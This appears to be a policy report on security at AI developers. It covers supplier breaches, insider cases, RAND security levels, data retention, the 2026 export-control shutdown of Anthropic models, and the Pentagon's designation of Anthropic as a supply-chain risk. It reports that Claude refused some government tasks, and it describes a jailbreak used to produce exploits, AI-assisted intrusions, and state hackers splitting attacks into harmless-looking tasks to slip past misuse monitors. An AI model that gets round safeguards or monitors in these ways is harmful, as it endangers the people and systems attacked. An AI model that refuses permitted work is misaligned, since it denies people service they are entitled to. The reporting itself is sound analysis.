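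A tampered model would be easier to deal with than Orion was in some ways. The developer could replace the model for all its customers within hours, without waiting for each of them to install anything. Code the model had already written would still be in customers' products, but people can read that code, which they can't do with the model. Northgate could have its programmers, or a model from a different developer, check each change before sending it to hospitals. Using a second supplier this way gives real protection against tampering, as long as the same attacker has not reached both.

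### An agent connected to many customers

An AI agent that works in many companies' systems resembles Drift but has broader permissions. Drift's access mostly let thieves read records. If Northgate lets an agent edit its code, a token theft like the one at Drift could lead to an attack like the one on SolarWinds. The thief could add a backdoor to Northgate's next update, and 300 hospitals would install it.

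So far, some of the clearest examples involve smaller companies that sell AI tools. Huntress (2026) describes how an attacker reached Vercel, which hosts websites, through Context.ai, an AI tool that one Vercel employee had connected to a work account. In October 2026, a break-in at OpenCode, an AI coding tool, may have exposed the keys that 1.4% of its users had stored for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). Frontier developers can afford better security than these firms, but their agents may hold access tokens for far more customers.

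After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week, but a thief who is still inside the supplier can take the new ones. Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses, but such a thief may be able to send requests from the supplier's own machines. Narrow permissions limit the damage even if the thief remains inside the supplier. If Northgate's agent can propose changes to the code but only a person can release them, a stolen token still exposes the code but is not enough to send an update to the hospitals.

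## Break-ins, leaks and insiders at AI developers

The known incidents at AI developers are much smaller than SolarWinds or the theft of Microsoft's signing key. As far as the public knows, nobody has stolen a leading model's weights or a list of partners' unfixed flaws from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But outsiders have read employees' discussions and customers' contact details, and used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. They usually got in through a supplier.

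### Incidents from 2023 to May 2026

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual who had taken nothing about customers or partners. OpenAI may have been right, but a company that has just been hacked is poorly placed to judge who the hacker works for. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes an outside commentator's warning that more sophisticated attackers could leave hidden ways back into an AI company and later disrupt its operations or shut them down.

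Leaks have also come through developers' customers and suppliers. In January 2024 the weights of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In November 2025 attackers broke into Mixpanel, which measured how visitors used OpenAI's website for programmers, and stole the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI said the stolen data included no prompts, passwords or keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

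In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished items from its blog in a data store that anyone could read. Two researchers found them, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, according to *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Secret. Markets Flinched* (2026), a post on the personal blog stephenvantran.pages.dev.

The same month, a break-in at a single supplier put several developers' secrets at risk. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers reached it through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to collect passwords and keys (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The code was gone within hours of being discovered, but Mercor says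 it was one of thousands of companies affected.

It is less clear what the thieves took from Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it took up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages and internal support tickets. The Record reported that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about the gang. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, because the data may have revealed how developers train their models.

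The best evidence that the Mercor leak mattered is a break-in on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Tech Brew (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private group on the chat service Discord got into Claude Mythos Preview. They used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from what the leak had revealed about Anthropic's past practices.

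The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. The claim that it did not use Mythos for hacking comes from one unnamed person. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. However, the group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic's reply that it was investigating "a report" suggests that the company had not noticed.

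In May, malicious code in TanStack, a set of free components for building websites, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. *OpenAI Confirms Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from the minor news site My AI News, reports that the attack exposed the certificates OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT and other apps, and that the company replaced them. A thief with such a certificate could make a tampered ChatGPT app look genuine, so of all these incidents, this one probably came closest to the SolarWinds attack.

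### Incidents from July to October 2026

On July 25, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that there were three of them. They used Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to exploit a flaw in a forum, and combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, a system that lets people use one login for many services. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems within three days. Hacktron says it took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Such accounts could contain code or notes about customers, much as Microsoft's mailboxes contained customers' passwords. Earlier that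 month, OpenAI's own AI agents had also reached some of the company's internal systems.

#### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say company leaders typically used the room to meet government officials and other executives, so the device could have picked up partners' secrets as well as OpenAI's.

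On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of placing a recording device. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that cameras had shown him nearly a dozen times in September near a room he had no authority to use. A camera that OpenAI later installed filmed him checking behind the room's television. Staff also found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

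Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations, and have not said what he wanted the recordings for. They allege that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). They also say that a Saudi military official booked and paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he bought their tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. The lawyers also say that the official is his wife's brother-in-law, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The defendant pleaded not guilty on November 6 and faces up to five years in prison.

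#### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

On October 26 the start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, which was founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was taking part in a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

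Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. The fullest account of Anthropic's reply is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story.

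Anthropic also told the Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the time after it changed targets. Cathedral sells security and has contracts with three federal agencies, so it benefits from alarm, while Anthropic has reason to play the matter down. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the problem was significant and common to most companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. This seems fair, since Anthropic accepts that the agents got in.

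### How the intruders got in

The table covers the incidents in which someone got into a developer's systems, models or meetings, or into a supplier that held its secrets. The last column relies mostly on the companies' own statements.

| Incident | Route | Reached | Apparently not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Direct attack | Discussions of its technology | Systems that hold its models; customer and partner data |
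| Mixpanel, 2025 | Outside supplier | OpenAI customers' contact details | Prompts, passwords and keys |
| Mercor, 2026 | Outside supplier | Mercor's data, including some of Anthropic's practices | Developers' own systems |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outside supplier | Use of the model | Anthropic's core systems |
| TanStack, 2026 | Outside supplier | Two OpenAI devices and signing certificates | No further access reported |
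| Hacktron, 2026 | Direct attack | OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts | Not stated |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Employee (alleged) | Possibly conversations in one room | Weights, source code and customer data |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Outside supplier | Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems | Customers' conversations, AI system code and weights |

Five of the eight cases came through suppliers. The true share may be lower, because a supplier that loses many customers' data has to tell all of them, while OpenAI kept the forum theft quiet for a year. Insider cases are probably the most undercounted, because an employee who reads files as part of the job and remembers or photographs them leaves much less evidence than someone who hides a recorder behind a television.

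Google's best-known case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the charges against Linwei Ding, an engineer accused of taking trade secrets about Google's own AI data centres while secretly working for two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he had been uploading files to a personal account for about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

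### State attackers, and misuse of public models

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state broke into Anthropic or OpenAI. Google was a victim of the 2009 Chinese campaign, long before it built frontier models. But states have tried to break in. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had emailed malicious software to its employees, and that its defences had blocked the emails. The Saudi contacts in the recorder case suggest that a foreign government may have been involved, but prosecutors have not charged the engineer with working for one.

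The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. The intruders at F5 stayed for at least a year before anyone found them, and Microsoft learned of its stolen key from a customer. A state would also have good reason to keep such a theft secret.

States have misused developers' public products, which is a different problem from breaking in. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Hackers working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. They needed only accounts, and the attack did not put Anthropic's own secrets at risk. The Discord group's use of Mythos falls between misuse and a break-in to steal secrets, because the group broke into a restricted service but is not known to have taken any stored secrets.

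Remedies for misuse can conflict with remedies for theft. To catch misuse, a developer has to examine what customers ask its models to do, and perhaps keep their requests for later investigation, but a thief who breaks in would want those records.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, sets out the best-known scale for rating a developer's defences. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights.

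| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
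| 5 | The same services' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes the protections of those below it. The lower levels mostly require good commercial practice, such as installing security patches promptly and using two-factor login. The higher levels require a developer to keep weights on a few isolated machines and to vet the staff who have access to them. RAND thought that level 5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from government security agencies to reach it.

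Developers' descriptions of their defences only partly match this scale. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most employees from stealing weights. The standard excluded states that specifically target the company and insiders with unusually good access, so it is roughly equivalent to level 3 without protection against those insiders. Google's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets, with higher levels for more dangerous models, but setting a target does not show that a company has met it. No developer has publicly demonstrated that it meets level 4.

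These statements are about model weights, and the defences around other systems look weaker. Hacktron needed three people and three days to get into OpenAI, an effort that would rank at about level 2 on RAND's scale. Cathedral has far more money, but its agents worked for only a few hours or days.

#### What a small budget now buys

RAND's budgets are based on the assumption that a difficult attack requires skilled people, which AI is making less reliable. Claude Opus 5 did part of Hacktron's work, and according to Chowdhary, Cathedral calls its agents autonomous. Both firms specialise in security, so their results don't show what an amateur could do with the same tools. Even so, a developer can no longer assume that a low-budget attack will be unsophisticated, and it will have to monitor its business systems as closely as the computers that hold its model weights.

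AI developers also have less time to patch the software they buy. The Deep View (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers now exploit 88% of known flaws within two days of publication. The figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers use, since they ignore most known flaws. A developer that updates its sales software once a month would be exposed for weeks.

### Whether protection for weights also protects partners

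Weights are unusually easy to guard in one respect, because the files are enormous. Anthropic's 2025 standard limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which would give the company a good chance of noticing. At that rate, descriptions of the 4,458 unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's backlog, at 20 kilobytes of text each, would take about a minute and a half to copy. Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases in little more than three minutes.

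Few people need to handle weights, because staff and customers can use a model without touching the file. But partner knowledge has to circulate to be useful. Someone in support reads Northgate's error reports, a salesperson notes which hospitals it supplies, an outside firm checks the flaws in its code, and Northgate's managers discuss their plans in a conference room. Cathedral entered systems where such information collects. A developer could therefore reach level 4 for its weights and still lose Northgate's secrets to a level 2 attacker.

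RAND's levels could still be useful here, because they are based on the attacker a company wants to stop. A developer could decide that its store of unfixed flaws should withstand a criminal gang, and that anything it learns about military plans should withstand an intelligence service. It would need different controls from those for weights, such as letting reviewers open only one flaw at a time and raising an alarm when someone opens fifty. It would also have to hold outside reviewers to the same level, since a thief will target whoever protects the same secret least well. These controls would slow the work down, and because maintainers are already waiting for reports, some of the harm from the delay would fall on the people the controls are meant to protect.

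### Holding less data

A developer cannot lose data it does not store. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Zero data retention generally means that a developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Automated checks could let Anthropic look for misuse without accumulating its customers' secrets.

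Suppose a developer keeps prompts for 30 days and a thief has access for ten. The thief can take 40 days of prompts, the 30 already stored and the ten that arrive during the break-in. If the developer stored no prompts, the thief could get at most ten days of them, and only by intercepting them while the models are processing them, which is harder than copying a database. In an intrusion as long as F5's, storing no prompts would prevent a much smaller share of the theft, because most of the stolen prompts would have arrived during the break-in.

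Zero retention also makes some misuse harder to detect. The Chinese hackers of 2025 divided their work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. A monitor that keeps nothing after checking each request might miss such a pattern, so it would probably have to store something, such as a risk score for each customer. If the developer also keeps flagged requests in full for staff to review, the most sensitive security work could be the most likely to be stored, because a customer testing its own defences can look a lot like an attacker.

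Deleting data gives less protection than never storing it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as evidence in The New York Times' copyright suit. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

Zero retention of prompts would not have protected the contact details that Cathedral reached or the conversations in OpenAI's conference room. It also would not empty Anthropic's store of unfixed flaws, which the company needs until maintainers repair them. Anthropic could keep less about each flaw, for example by deleting the steps to reproduce it once the maintainer has confirmed it. A developer could also request a new credential for each agent task and discard it afterwards, so that a thief would find only the few in use at that moment. An agent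 working overnight would still need a way to get the next credential, and the developer would have to guard that too.

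## Two government orders that cut off access to Claude in 2026

Customers can lose an AI developer's service even when nobody has attacked the developer. The US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in two disputes in 2026. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems after a disagreement over contract terms. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. These disputes are the best evidence so far on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully customers can replace a supplier.

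### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, GovConWire reports, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available.

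Customers had practically no notice. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, from the minor news site devtake, describes how the programmer Simon Willison logged a successful request to Fable 5 before the next returned an error. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many companies' models, also suspended Fable 5 and told customers it did not know whether access would return. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though that figure probably counts everyone who could have used it in its first few days. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

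The government has not published the order or its reasons. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the researchers used it to look for software flaws and produce exploits.

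Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

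Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account against evidence the government has kept private. But the government later let Fable 5 return with a fix that blocks the technique most but not all of the time. This suggests the government did not think the model itself was too dangerous to sell.

The order's legal basis is also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Using one to cut off every foreigner in the world was unprecedented,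 and it is hard to see how a few software flaws relate to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

#### The terms of the models' return

In late June the government let US organisations it considered trustworthy use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as quickly as possible.

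In return, Anthropic added filters that detect attempts to use the Amazon technique and pass them to a weaker model. It admitted that the filters would also catch harmless requests more often. It agreed to give the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and to share what it learns about jailbreaks and misuse. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. If the government adopted such a scale, customers would have a better idea of what might cause another shutdown.

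Anthropic had already required Fable 5's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks on the safeguards. Keeping this data increased the amount that could be stolen. Anthropic later offered businesses a way to avoid this storage.

### The Pentagon's dispute over contract terms

The fullest account of the Pentagon dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate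 what AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

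Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
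| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, theft of data or other manipulation of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge suspended the designation in March and struck it down on August 27 | Judges refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |

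The 2018 designation has therefore stayed in force. When Lin struck down the other designation, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

#### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance during the two years the restrictions had been in place. A four-page memo by Michael contained the whole justification for the designation, including a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael was still sending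 Amodei contract language and wrote "we are very close here".

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot do this. Anthropic gives the department a copy of the model, which runs on the department's systems, and cannot change that copy, shut it down or see what users type. If Anthropic had stopped cooperating, the military could have kept using its copy, whereas Fable 5's customers lost their model the same day. A customer that runs its own copy is much better protected against a sudden loss of service, although the copy gradually goes out of date.

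#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority interpreted "manipulate" in the 2018 law to include controlling a product so that it refuses to do something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the point about remote control by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The military needs those new versions and can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

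The majority also pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president. The evidence of refusals is weaker than it sounds, because the best-documented ones happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model and not the version for national security work.

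Anthropic's constitutional arguments also failed. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It also held that the department could notify Anthropic after the exclusion, because the company later had a fair chance to respond.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers hostile acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises the same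 concern. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

Henderson's interpretation seems better, because the majority's could cover almost any supplier that enforces licence terms. But the majority was responding to a real problem, which is that a commander needs to know in advance what a model will refuse to do, and testing cannot cover every request.

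#### Where the designation stands

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so both rulings can stand. MeriTalk explains that Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies. Contractors can use Claude except in their Pentagon work. Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic was far wider. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had already conceded in March that the designation under the 2010 law did not go that far.

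On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing plausible. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling.

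A supply-chain risk designation removes a supplier, whereas rules for critical infrastructure usually aim to keep one working. The designation does not require Anthropic to guard its partners' secrets better, report break-ins or keep its service running, and it does not bring the company any government help against hackers. It also does not erase what Anthropic has already learned about the military.

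### Whether a supplier can be both a risk and indispensable

At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened either to expel Anthropic as a danger or to compel it to keep working as an essential supplier. Lin thought these threats were inconsistent. She also noted that in April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it. She thought nobody who really feared sabotage would do that.

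The government's supporters answer that dependence makes the risk serious. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when a supplier it can't do without keeps control over lawful uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche similarly argued that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

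This answer is sound but incomplete. A hospital that depends completely on medication software from Northgate, the hypothetical supplier, can worry for that reason that Northgate might withdraw it. But the 2010 law covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, such as planting a hidden flaw, and not a supplier's refusal to do a task. The two threats would also have had opposite effects, since the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in military systems and the designation would have removed it.

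The department's timetable is harder to defend. The department said the danger was too urgent to hear Anthropic's side first, yet it kept using Claude for months, a contradiction that Anthropic stressed in a court filing quoted by Law&Crime. A department that depends on a product has good reason to withdraw it gradually, but if it could take 180 days to remove Claude, it could probably have waited a few weeks for Anthropic's reply.

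Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that contractors used Claude too, and that examining each of their uses would have been slow and expensive.

### How hard Claude was to replace

The time that customers needed varied from days to more than six months.

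| Customer | What it lost | What it used instead | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5, June | One new model | Older Claude models or rivals' models were available | Access returned after 19 days |
| Civilian agencies, February–March | All Claude models | Mostly not stated | Days to switch Claude off |
| A contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration | Claude | A competing model | Apparently less than a month |
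| Pentagon | All Claude models | Rivals' models, including ChatGPT and Grok | About 90% complete after six months |

Civilian agencies acted fastest. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. They could probably act so quickly because little of their work depended on Claude. But replacing a model is much harder than switching it off. After announcing that it would disable Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, restored Claude on April 3, after Lin's first ruling.

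The Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline, which fell on September 1. Nine days later, Michael said the move was about 90% complete. Lin's rulings don't explain the delay, because they left the department free to change suppliers. An agency with less money or determination would probably need longer.

Nobody has published how much it cost to replace Claude. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said that some members would have to redesign products they sell to the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That forecast was based on the much wider ban that Lin blocked, and it covers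 Anthropic's losses, not what customers spent on switching.

The June shutdown was a mild test. Fable 5 was only days old, so few customers could have built anything important on it. Customers also still had Anthropic's older models. In its defence, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, which implies that customers had other alternatives, at least for simple tasks. Mythos 5's users, including parts of the NSA, had chosen it for harder work and were probably worse off.

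In a short shutdown, a substitute model is useful only if the customer has prepared it beforehand. If Northgate's software had relied on Fable 5 to turn doctors' notes into pharmacy orders, its programmers might have connected a different model in an afternoon, but they would then have had to check that it never misread a dose. If the tests had taken six weeks, Fable 5 would have returned before they finished, and the hospitals would have spent 19 days ordering drugs on paper. If Northgate had tested a second model in advance, the interruption might have lasted an hour.

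Even a tested substitute may become unavailable if it comes from the same country. The US government could send OpenAI or Google the same kind of letter, and a hospital in Germany with two American suppliers could lose both. Andrew Bloster of the software company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on models that can disappear from the global market. He pointed to growing interest in sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country controls itself.

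Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use their AI tools. If developers could check nationality reliably, American customers would keep their access during the next such order. Foreign customers might then wait longer to regain access, because fewer Americans would be pressing the government to lift the order.

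### Comparison with the CrowdStrike outage

A much shorter failure in 2024 did far more visible damage. On July 19, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

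Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but its customers' computers kept working, and people could use another model or do the task themselves. The harm from an outage depends more on how much other work stops than on how long the outage lasts. CrowdStrike's software ran on computers that airlines and hospitals needed for almost everything. A hospital that sent every drug order through one AI model would be in a similar position, though it would probably recover faster once the problem was solved, because a developer can switch a model back on for all its customers without sending anyone to repair their machines.

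## Naming AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States

Designating AI a critical infrastructure sector would aim to keep suppliers working and help them resist attack, whereas the two government orders of 2026 took Claude away from customers. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the president to make the designation, and AI industry groups have lobbied for it too. Under American law, however, the designation brings companies much more help than obligation.

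### The definition and the 16 sectors

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in 42 U.S.C. § 5195c as systems and assets so vital to the United States that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. These can be physical or virtual, so software and data can qualify. Congress did not define "debilitating", and successive administrations have read the law broadly.

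The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors (CISA, 2026): chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water.

Each sector's main contact in the government is its lead agency, officially called a "sector risk management agency". The Treasury leads for financial services, for example, and CISA leads for eight sectors. According to a CISA (2024) charter, lead agencies also help respond to incidents and prepare for emergencies.

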